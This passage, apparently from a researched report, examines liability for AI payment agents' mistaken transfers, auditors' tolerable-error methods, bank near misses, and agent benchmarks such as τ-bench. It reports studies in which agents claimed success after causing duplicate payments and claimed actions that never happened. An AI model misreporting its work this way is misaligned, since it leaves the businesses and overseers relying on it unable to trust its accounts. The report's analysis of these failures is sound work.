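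By that time Revlon had filed for bankruptcy. If the loan had been due in August 2020, Citibank might well have lost the $500 million through the same error. The cost of a wrong payment can depend on who receives it and what they were owed, which neither the agent nor its developers control.

### When a US consumer's agent gets it wrong

Citibank made its own mistake, so the bank would clearly bear the loss if the lenders kept the money. It is harder to say who bears the loss when a customer's agent makes the mistake. Suppose someone in Ohio gives a personal agent their bank login and asks it to pay the household bills, and the agent sends $900 to a former landlord.

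Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, limits the consumer's loss if the transfer was unauthorised. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report on US banks' new terms. After that the limit rises to $500, and customers who ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. The text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, lets the bank charge the customer these amounts only if it has made certain disclosures. But if the transfer counts as authorised, the limits don't apply and the customer loses $900.

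*Part 1005*, as reproduced by BankersOnline, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", such as a card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer notifies the bank.

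If an agent is treated like a co-worker, the customer bears the loss when the landlord receives money by mistake. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, takes this view and presumes the transfer is authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The bankers' association is slightly more cautious, writing that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes and that it is uncertain how existing rules apply.

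Most of the uncertainty is about the word "person". PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that software has no legal personhood in the United States, so it can't own property or owe damages. A consumer's lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion for a person with the customer's login doesn't cover a program. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person. If the agent is only a tool, like a banking app, a court might decide that the customer used it to initiate the transfer, which would then not be unauthorised. The customer might do better to argue that the person is the company that runs the agent, but the bank can reply that the exclusion applies because the customer gave that company the login.

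Regulation E can also be read in consumers' favour, because it requires banks to investigate and correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another law firm, warns that banks may "unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" that agents get transactions wrong. A payment to the wrong landlord is incorrect in the everyday sense, but this part of the rule seems to concern transfers that the bank carried out wrongly, and here the bank followed the order it received. The commentary on people who exceed their authority fits the facts better, so the banks probably have the stronger case on the present wording. According to Colliander, no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as such an authorised intermediary.

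Liability changes if the agent belongs to the bank. The same commentary frees consumers from liability for erroneous transfers by a bank's employee. It doesn't mention software, but it would be strange if a bank could escape the rule by replacing the employee with an agent.

### The banks' warnings of autumn 2026

Several large US banks have tried to use their customer agreements to settle who bears the loss. They had some reason to hurry, because banks had detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

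Colliander reports that JPMorgan Chase changed the terms for its digital services on 27 October 2026, and that Bank of America warned its customers the same day against giving their login details to AI agents. JPMorgan's new terms forbid customers to let third parties log in with their details. Customers who let in an outside AI anyway take on all the risks and losses, including losses from actions the agent wasn't supposed to take. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) includes Citi among the banks that issued such warnings. Some banks also moved to block outside agents altogether.

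Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Under the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), it may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came from the customer. The full agreement goes further, according to Colliander's account, in which the customer uses an agent at their own risk and is responsible for anything it does beyond its instructions, while the bank has no duty to check the agent's authority and doesn't monitor its transactions.

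Wells Fargo has largely extended its existing rule for a spouse or bookkeeper to software. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for all actions by people they had authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this.

Under the new part, the customer must withdraw the agent's access in good time, keep evidence of having done so and show it to the bank on request. A Wells Fargo spokesperson, whom Colliander quotes from American Banker, explained that customers can grant and withdraw access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a fair point, but the requirement may go further than the law. Regulation E calls for the consumer to notify the bank, and the federal statute behind it forbids agreements that waive the rights the statute gives consumers. A customer who told Wells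 Fargo in time but kept no evidence of having disconnected the agent would therefore have a good argument against the requirement. In the same American Banker article, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carries on regardless.

Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms apply only as far as the law allows, so they can't make a transfer authorised if Regulation E treats it as unauthorised. The terms may still discourage customers from complaining, and few people will go to court over $900.

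The facts of a dispute will also be hard to establish. "Consumers approve goals, not every click," Kacy Kim, a marketing professor, told Wired in a comment that Colliander quotes in Swedish. The customer in Ohio approved paying bills, but nobody wrote down whether that included paying the old landlord. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the problem for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

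Lawyers expect these disputes to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Regulators are also reportedly examining the banks' liability policies and whether they treat customers unfairly (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

### Credit cards

A US consumer whose agent pays by credit card has a better chance of getting the money back, although the test for authorisation is no easier. Goodwin explains that a credit card payment is authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. The card networks' promise that cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised transactions may therefore be little help.

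But the law also lets consumers dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed. This helps with only some of an agent's mistakes. A merchant that charges the card twice for one order has made an error, but if the agent places the order twice, the merchant has received two valid orders and may have shipped both. The customer can refuse or return the second parcel and may win the dispute, in which case the merchant pays for the shipping and perhaps a chargeback fee, despite having done nothing wrong.

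### Business payments in the United States

Regulation E protects only consumers. If the furniture maker were an American company and paid Musterholz by wire, the payment would fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on funds transfers that the US states have adopted.

Under Article 4A, what a company meant to pay matters little. If the company and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, such as a login and a code, and an order passes it, the bank can generally treat the order as the company's own. An order that the company's AI agent sends with the company's credentials would pass. If the name and account number in the order belong to different people, the recipient's bank may rely on the number unless it knows about the mismatch.

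There is a narrow exception for erroneous orders. It covers an order to the wrong recipient, an order for too much and a duplicate, which are among the likeliest mistakes for a payment agent. The company escapes the loss if it can show all of the following:

- It had agreed with the bank on a procedure for detecting errors of this kind.
- It followed the procedure itself.
- The bank didn't follow it, and would have caught the error if it had.

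Suppose the furniture maker and its bank had agreed that the bank would hold any payment that repeated an invoice number. If the agent then paid INV-20871 twice and the bank let both payments through, the bank would have to bear the loss from the second payment and try to recover the money from Musterholz. Without such an agreement, the furniture maker bears the loss. The company must also check its statements and report an error within a reasonable time, at most 90 days, or it may have to compensate the bank for losses that the delay caused.

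If the bank makes the mistake, the bank bears the loss. A bank that receives one order for $12,480 and sends the money twice can charge its customer only once. So it matters a good deal to a business whether its own agent or the bank's caused the duplicate.

### The EU and the UK

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the EU's current payment services directive, a bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer bears at most EUR 50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has kept nearly the same rules, with a limit of £35. A bank could well argue that a customer who gives their login to an unlicensed agent has been grossly negligent.

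A payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. A customer who told an agent to "keep the bills paid" could reasonably argue that they never consented to paying a former landlord. If a licensed firm initiates an unauthorised payment through the bank's official channel, the bank must refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was responsible, which keeps the customer out of any dispute between the two companies.

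The rule is harsher when the account number is wrong. The bank has executed the order correctly, so it owes the customer only a reasonable effort to recover the money. Under the EU's newer rules on checking the payee's name, however, a bank must refund a payment that went to the wrong account because the bank failed to carry out the check properly. If the agent ignored the bank's warning, the customer generally bears the loss. Businesses have even less protection, since they can agree with their bank to drop many of these rules.

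The UK also requires banks to reimburse many victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers fraud but not honest mistakes, so a consumer whose agent picked the wrong payee by mistake gets nothing from it. For credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000, the card company shares the seller's liability if the seller breaks the contract, but a seller who delivers what the agent mistakenly ordered hasn't broken the contract.

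### Claims against the vendor and the insurer

A company that can't recover the money from the recipient or the bank might turn to the firm that supplied the agent. The American Banker opinion article *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* suggests that liability could shift to the AI platforms. However, another American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, says that vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees in their contracts. If the furniture maker pays EUR 300 a month for its agent, it could recover at most EUR 3,600 of a EUR 12,480 loss, and it would first have to show that the vendor was at fault.

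Insurance may not cover the loss. The same article reports that since 1 January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion may have limited effect on wrong payments, because these policies mainly cover injury and property damage and often would not have covered a misdirected transfer anyway. Crime policies typically cover theft and fraud, which do not include an agent paying the wrong supplier by mistake.

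## How do banks and auditors decide how much error is tolerable?

The furniture maker will probably bear most of the losses from its agent's mistakes, so it must decide how many mistakes it can accept. It can't insist on none, since its clerks make mistakes too. Banks and auditors have been making such decisions about people and ordinary software for decades, and much of their method also applies to agents.

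### Internal controls

An internal control is a step a company builds into its work to prevent or detect errors and fraud. US listed companies have had to keep such controls over their accounts since 1977. The law requires the controls to provide reasonable assurance, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that no practical system can guarantee accounts free of serious error.

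The furniture maker might use these controls on its payments:

| Control | How it could work | An error it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Whoever changes a supplier's account number can't also release payments | The agent invents an account number and pays into it |
| Dual approval | A manager releases every payment that the agent prepares above EUR 5,000 | A misplaced decimal point |
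| Reconciliation | A clerk compares the ledger with the bank statement each morning | A duplicate payment |
| Independent review | An accountant from outside the department checks old payments against the invoices and the agent's tool calls | A habit of paying before checking |

Separation of duties and dual approval are preventive controls, which work before the money leaves. Reconciliation and review are detective controls, which find errors afterward. Finding an error that late can't reverse an instant transfer, but it can prevent the same mistake from happening again.

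Large banks also divide the work of controlling errors among departments, an arrangement often called the three lines of defence. The business unit that makes the payments runs the everyday controls and answers for the errors. Separate risk and compliance staff set limits, question the unit's methods and track losses. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. If a payments unit starts using an agent, its managers are responsible for the agent's errors, even if the technology department or an outside vendor built it.

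Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, auditors should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. They also may not conclude that a control works just because someone told them it does. An agent's account of its own work deserves similar caution, since the agents in Li's experiment usually reported success even after causing a duplicate.

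### Materiality and tolerable error

An error in a company's accounts is **material** if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Auditors often start from a percentage of profit, such as 5%, which would be EUR 1 million for a company with an annual profit of EUR 20 million. But the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone. A much smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

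Auditors then set limits for individual accounts. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines **tolerable misstatement** as the largest amount by which an account can be wrong without making the financial statements materially wrong, after allowing for errors elsewhere. In one of its examples, the limit is $50,000 for an account of $1 million. In another, an auditor examines one item in twenty, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole account, which would exceed a $50,000 limit.

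Auditors also test whether people carry out the controls. The **tolerable rate** is the highest rate of deviations from a control that an auditor would accept and still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has little other evidence, and 10% or more if the auditor relies on it less or has other tests.

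These figures count deviations, which are missed steps such as a payment that nobody approved. The payment itself may still be correct, so a 5% deviation rate does not mean that one payment in twenty is wrong. Suppose the furniture maker's manager forgets to approve 5% of payments and the agent gets 1% of payments wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, one payment in 2,000 will be both wrong and unapproved.

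Auditors should generally examine every item in which a single error could exceed the tolerable misstatement, rather than rely on a sample. Agent B in the earlier example lost EUR 250,000 on one payment in 10,000, and a sample would probably have missed that payment. A company that followed the auditors' practice would check all of Agent B's large payments and sample the small ones.

Materiality is a poor guide to how much a company should be willing to lose, because it concerns whether investors can trust the accounts. If an AI agent misdirected EUR 300,000 in payments at a company with a materiality limit of EUR 1 million, the error might be immaterial, but managers would have good reason to switch the agent off.

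### Small errors and serious weaknesses

Auditors grade weaknesses in a company's controls as well as errors in its accounts. The PCAOB's definitions in AS 2201 come to roughly this:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Control deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or badly carried out, so that staff can't prevent or detect misstatements in good time |
| Significant deficiency | A deficiency that falls short of a material weakness but deserves the attention of those who oversee financial reporting |
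| Material weakness | A deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going unprevented and undetected |

Several deficiencies can add up to a material weakness, and one material weakness is enough for the auditor to declare the company's controls ineffective. The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large the misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. Auditors don't have to express the likelihood as a percentage.

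Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays a EUR 40 courier bill twice, and the courier returns the extra money. If this happened because a clerk scanned the bill twice, and the next morning's reconciliation caught it, the company has little to worry about. But suppose it happened because the payment tool lacks idempotency keys, and the company compares its ledger with the bank statement only once a quarter. The same fault could then duplicate a EUR 250,000 payment for machinery, and nobody might notice for three months. The company has lost nothing in either case, but an auditor would judge the second far more severely because so much more money is exposed.

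Auditors also consider whether a mistake came from carelessness or from misunderstood instructions. With an agent, a misunderstanding is usually more worrying, because the agent may repeat it whenever the same situation comes up.

Auditors have to test a control itself and may not infer that it works because they found no misstatements. Otherwise they could miss a problem like the one in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, where agents often acted before checking.

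### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion, more than 30 times the bank's total assets, when it meant to send $280. The fullest account comes from the Financial Times, which saw an internal report on the incident. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of that article, it happened like this:

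1. In mid-March, a screening system for sanctions blocked four payments, $280 in total, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system.
2. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that the bank rarely used.
3. The amount field on this screen already contained 15 zeros. The employee was supposed to delete them and didn't.
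4. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, missed the error too, and the credit went through at the start of the next business day.
5. Ninety minutes after the credit appeared, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances.
6. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

No money left the bank. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that other controls would have stopped it. Citigroup did not confirm the amount.

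The bank is surely right that it couldn't have paid out $81 trillion, but its screen was still badly designed and the reviewer's check still failed. The size of the error made it harmless and presumably helped the third employee notice it. If the employee at the backup screen had deleted most of the zeros and turned $280 into $280,000, the bank could easily have paid that sum, and the difference might not have stood out in its balances.

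The same month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business pasted an account number into the field for the amount. As a result, the bank almost moved about $6 billion to a customer's account, and it detected the mistake on the next business day (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). Citigroup has since introduced a tool to vet unusually large payments across the company, according to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*.

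Banks call it a **near miss** when they process the wrong amount but get the money back. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 in 2023, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. Former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that near misses this large were unusual at US banks.

Dual approval failed to stop the $81 trillion credit, as it had failed to stop the payment to Revlon's lenders. In both cases, the reviewers looked at much the same information as the person who made the mistake. The employee who caught the credit was looking at the balances instead.

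### What banks record

Citigroup told two US regulators about the credit, but banks don't have to report near misses, so no comprehensive public figures exist. Banks keep better records of actual losses. These losses fall under operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international rules on bank capital, sorts operational losses into seven types, including fraud, damage to buildings and system failures. An agent's payment errors would mostly fall under "execution, delivery and process management", which covers failed transactions and disputes with suppliers. The committee wrote its examples with staff and ordinary software in mind, but they fit agents quite well.

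| What the agent does | The committee's example |
|---|---|
| Enters EUR 1,248,000.00 for EUR 12,480.00 | Data entry, maintenance or loading error |
| Misreads a due date and pays late | Missed deadline or responsibility |
| Records a payment under the wrong company | Accounting error / entity attribution error |
| Uses the payment tool wrongly | Model / system misoperation |

A clerk's typing error would go into the same category as the agent's, so the category alone won't show how much money agents lose. WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* reports that the loss categories the European Banking Authority (EBA) published in August 2025 come with extra flags, which experts think could help banks track losses connected with AI.

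ORX is an association of financial firms that pool their loss data. Its *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* puts the operational losses reported by member banks at EUR 13.8 billion in 2024, compared with an average of EUR 23.8 billion a year over the previous five years. Much of the fall was in losses from misconduct towards customers and from execution, delivery and process management. ORX suggests that digitalisation may have helped, which is plausible, but a few very large cases can change these totals a great deal from one year to the next.

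ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026), which covers 79 banks, reports another low for 2025, but also that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. Only members and paying customers can see ORX's breakdown by type of loss, so there is no free figure for execution errors alone. ORX's database holds 1,292,110 events with total losses of EUR 674 billion, or about EUR 520,000 per event. In the EU, the main causes of operational losses in 2025 were cyber threats, fraud and legal risks, according to the EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2025).

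Under the Basel rules, the formula for how much capital larger banks must hold also includes their average losses over the past ten years. For a bank whose losses match the level the formula assumes, a EUR 1 million loss adds roughly EUR 440,000 to its required capital for the next ten years. National regulators may exclude past losses from the calculation, as those in the EU and the UK have done.

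These records are of limited use for estimating an error rate. Losses under EUR 20,000 generally don't enter the calculation, so if the furniture maker were a bank, it could leave out a duplicate payment of EUR 12,480. The $81 trillion credit doesn't count either, because it caused no loss. The banks also report how many losses they had but not how many transactions they processed, so even 1.29 million events can't show how often a payment goes wrong.

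### Is there a required accuracy for agents?

As of early December 2026, no regulator or standard-setter appears to have set a minimum accuracy for AI agents that handle money. Neither the two PCAOB standards nor the Basel rules on operational risk contain one. The 5% and 10% in AS 2315 are examples to help auditors test controls, and the auditor chooses the actual rate. If a vendor advertises an agent as accurate enough for regulators, buyers can ask which rule it meets.

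A single error limit would not work well, because some errors cost much more than others. In the earlier example, a limit strict enough for Agent B would keep Agent A from doing useful work, and one loose enough for Agent A could bankrupt a company that used Agent B.

The furniture maker can work out its own limit from how much it can afford to lose. Suppose it makes 400 ordinary payments a month, averaging EUR 5,000, and usually recovers 80% of a misdirected sum. Each error costs it about EUR 1,000. If it is willing to lose EUR 500 a month on average, it can accept one error every two months, or one in 800 payments. This is a limit on the **residual error rate**, the share of payments that are still wrong after every check. The limit wouldn't suit a EUR 150,000 payment, because a company with EUR 200,000 in the bank can't average out a loss of that size.

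### People make mistakes too

A defender of agents could reasonably object that nobody holds clerks to one error in 800. Evidence suggests that many clerks would fail that test without help.

Good figures for payment clerks are hard to find, but researchers have measured data entry in medicine, where staff copy patients' details into databases. Garza and colleagues pooled many such studies and found that about 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person typed them in, and 0.14% when two people typed them separately and somebody resolved the differences. The error rate was 6.57% when staff had to find the information in medical records and interpret it.

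Accounts departments both type in data and interpret documents. If a clerk types five fields for each payment and gets 0.29% of them wrong, about 1.4% of payments will contain an error before anybody checks them. The real figure could be higher, because reading an untidy invoice is closer to interpreting a medical record. But a clerk who deals with the same forty suppliers every month might do better, and check digits would catch some errors.

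Barchard and Pace (2011) compared ways of checking typed data in an experiment with 195 students. Those who checked their entries by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice and compared the versions, and did not do statistically significantly better than those who didn't check at all. The participants weren't bank staff, but the result makes it less surprising that Citigroup's second official overlooked a row of zeros.

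Bank records also suggest that people cause many operational incidents. *Operational risk patterns in New Zealand banking*, by Zhao, El-Jahel and Margaritis, examined more than 5,000 incidents at a large bank between 2007 and 2023. Human factors, such as poor training and skipped procedures, accounted for more than half. System failures were rarer, but the human errors tended to have milder consequences. The incidents covered much more than payments.

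So an agent doesn't have to be perfect to match a clerk. But comparing their error rates can mislead, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, as in the earlier example of the ambiguous date. Suppose 1,000 invoices carry such a date, and the furniture maker splits them evenly among twenty clerks. If one clerk misreads the date, 50 payments go out on the wrong day, whereas an agent that handles all the invoices and makes the same mistake could get all 1,000 wrong. A second copy of the model may not help much as a checker, because it could well read the date the same way.

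People can also share a misunderstanding, as the three who handled Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders did. But a company's clerks learned their jobs in different places, and one of them may ask a question the others haven't thought of.

An agent's errors can be easier to find and correct than a clerk's. A program can record every tool call, with its amount, account number and date. If an agent has misread 1,000 dates and somebody finds one, a search of the log can turn up the other 999, whereas a tired clerk's typing error doesn't help anyone find the others. A corrected prompt also reaches every copy of the agent at once, and editing it takes less time than retraining twenty clerks.

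Under AS 2201, auditors generally expect a control automated with ordinary software to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company manages its computer systems properly. If they have tested an automated control and can confirm that nobody has changed it since, they may not need to repeat the test the next year.

An agent fits this rule badly. It can respond differently to the same request, and its vendor may replace the model. The PCAOB warns that even an ordinary software control may depend on other data, such as a table of interest rates, but an agent's behaviour depends on everything in the conversation, including whatever the supplier wrote on the invoice. A new instruction that fixes the dates could cause mistakes elsewhere, so the company has to test the agent again after each correction.

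A log is useful only if somebody reads it in time, and nobody at Knight Capital acted on the emails about its software fault. An agent that makes 200 payments an hour can make 1,600 in an eight-hour day before a clerk does the daily reconciliation. Software is easier to correct, which is a real advantage, but with instant transfers a correction mostly protects the next day's payments.

### The agent or the whole process?

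When auditors decide how much error they can tolerate at one stage, they take the other stages into account. An appendix to AS 2315 expresses this as a formula:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk that a serious error in an account escapes every check. IR is the risk that such an error arises in the first place, CR is the risk that the company's own controls miss it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's broader comparisons miss it, such as a comparison with last year's figures. TD is the risk that the auditor's detailed tests of individual items miss it. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5% and assumes the worst about IR, setting it at 100%. If the company's controls would miss half of such errors and the comparisons 30%, the detailed tests may miss up to a third:

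TD = 0.05 / (1 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.33

If auditors had no other checks to rely on, their detailed tests could miss only 5%. The PCAOB offers the formula as a planning aid because auditors mostly have to estimate its inputs.

The furniture maker can reason in the same way about its limit of one wrong payment in 800, or 0.125%. Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong. A program that compares each payment with the company's records misses a quarter of these errors, and a manager who approves the payments misses 40% of the rest:

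1% × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.1%

The company stays within its limit, although the agent's error rate alone is eight times that limit. But the multiplication works only if the manager can catch errors that the program has missed. If the manager approves payments by reading the agent's summary of the invoice, the summary will probably contain the same wrong amount. The manager then catches almost no errors, and about 0.25% of payments go out wrong, which is twice the limit.

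The furniture maker needs to judge the whole process, including the agent's instructions, the payment tool and the people who approve the payments, because a better agent doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong payments. If a new model halves the agent's error rate to 0.5% but payments then go out without the manager's approval, 0.125% of them will be wrong, more than before.

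## What do general agent benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

The furniture maker's calculation assumed that its agent gets 1% of payments wrong before anyone checks them. A company that wants a measured figure can easily find benchmark scores, and by early 2026 several models were solving 98% or 99% of the tasks in one well-known test. Subtracting such a score from 100% does not necessarily give the agent's error rate on payments.

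### How τ-bench works

In τ-bench, the agent gets tools and a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees.

In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her instructions are to find out how much each option would save and pick the one that saves more. They include the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

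The agent has to find the order, apply the rule, work out both amounts and carry out her choice. To pass, the final database must show that the shop has accepted the bottle for return and will refund her credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores zero if it also exchanges the chair or chooses another card for the refund.

A pass doesn't prove that the agent behaved properly. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass this task without asking the customer to confirm the return, even though the shop's policy requires it. When they removed the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had apparently solved most of them by common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more unusual, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline result is probably more relevant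 to a company with unusual payment rules.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that between 27% and 78% of agents' successes on τ-bench contained at least one violation, such as breaking the policy, misstating it to the customer, or claiming to have done something that never happened. The three agents ran on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The researchers used GPT-5 to look for violations in whole conversations, so it judged its own conversations as well as the other models', although the researchers examined 131 cases by hand. Many of the violations would not cost anyone money. The result still fits Lin and colleagues' findings.

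### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When τ-bench came out in June 2024, the best agent, running on GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures on the shop tasks. In about 55% of them, the agent put a wrong value into a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19%, it did only part of what the customer wanted.

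Those scores are now out of date. A successor benchmark, τ²-bench, added a telecom setting in which the agent helps customers fix technical problems. The scores below come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on its tests of the model.

| Model | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.3% | 98.0% |
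| GPT-5.2 | 82.0% | 98.7% |

In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that the model scored 98.0% on the telecom tasks. This is slightly below the older GPT-5.2's score, but OpenAI stresses that it ran the test without tuning the agent's instructions. When scores are this close to 100%, such details can affect the result more than the choice of model does.

Anthropic gave no airline score because the test's policy still had loopholes that Anthropic had reported months earlier. Researchers at Princeton University instead use a cleaned-up set of 26 airline tasks, on which GPT-5.5 scores 79.5%. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed the original test, has since released τ³-Bench, which corrects the airline, retail and telecom tasks and includes a much harder banking section.

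The near-perfect scores come from the technical support tasks. On the shop tasks, where agents handle returns and refunds, the best model in the table still failed about one task in twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time or at different ones. Two other measures help show this. Yao and colleagues' **pass^k** is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. The older **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

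Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds six times. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight attempts. In 15 of these pairs both attempts succeeded, and in 27 at least one did. The estimate of pass^2 for this task is therefore 15/28, or 54%, while pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. In general, for n attempts with c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

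Pass@k measures whether an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. This suits programming, because a programmer can have an agent write ten versions of a program, keep one that passes the tests, and discard the rest. Wrong bank transfers can't be discarded in the same way, so pass^k, which measures whether all k attempts succeed, is more useful for payments.

An agent's pass^4 score equals its average success rate raised to the fourth power only if every task is equally hard for it. Three agents that each average 80% success on ten invoices can therefore have different pass^4 scores.

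| Agent | Chance of success on each invoice | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% on eight invoices, 0% on two | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 80% on all ten | 41% | 99.8% |
| Third | 100% on five, 60% on the other five | 56% | 99% |

Only the second agent's pass^4 equals 0.80 to the fourth power. When tasks vary in difficulty, pass^4 is higher than the average raised to the fourth power, because an agent that succeeds at an easy task will usually succeed at it again. In Cao and colleagues' results, GPT-5 averaged 0.79 in the shop, which would give a pass^4 of 0.39, but its measured pass^4 was 0.58. In the airline, its average of 0.60 would give 0.13, but the measured figure was 0.44.

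In the shop, GPT-5's pass@4 was 0.92. It succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the tasks, failed on all four at 8%, and had mixed results on the remaining 34%. That last group would worry the furniture maker most. If the agent always fails on invoices from a certain supplier, the company can find this out and give those invoices to a clerk, but it can't do that with intermittent failures.

A month's payments need another calculation because the furniture maker pays 400 different invoices once each. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole batch right is the product of the chances for each invoice. Using the average success rate for every invoice overstates that chance when the rates differ. The second agent has an 11% chance of paying all ten invoices correctly, while the first has no chance because it always fails on two of them.

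As average scores approach 100%, inconsistency matters less. Claude Opus 4.6's telecom score of 99.25% is an average over five trials. Any task it failed even once has a failure rate of at least 20%, so an overall failure rate of 0.75% means it solved at least 96% of the tasks in all five trials. For an agent this good, pass^k adds little information beyond the average, and it matters more whether the tasks resemble the company's own.

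### Small errors over many steps

The furniture maker's payment took four tool calls. A longer job, such as working through a disputed account with a supplier, could easily take 30. If the job succeeds only when every call is right, and each call independently has a 99% chance of being right, the agent has a 74% chance of finishing correctly (0.99 to the 30th power).

| Success per step | 4 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
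|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.1% | 74.0% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

To finish a 30-step job correctly 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 3,000 steps.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent doesn't correct its mistakes, so it doesn't prove that agents can never do long jobs, though people sometimes use it to argue that. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 30 steps correctly rises from 74% to 97%. Agents do recover from many errors. When the Princeton researchers deliberately made tools return errors, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy.

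An agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it in time. A tool that returns "account not found" gives the agent a reason to look again. If the agent copies another supplier's valid account number, nothing looks wrong until the money has gone. Recovery therefore helps most with the read actions before a payment.

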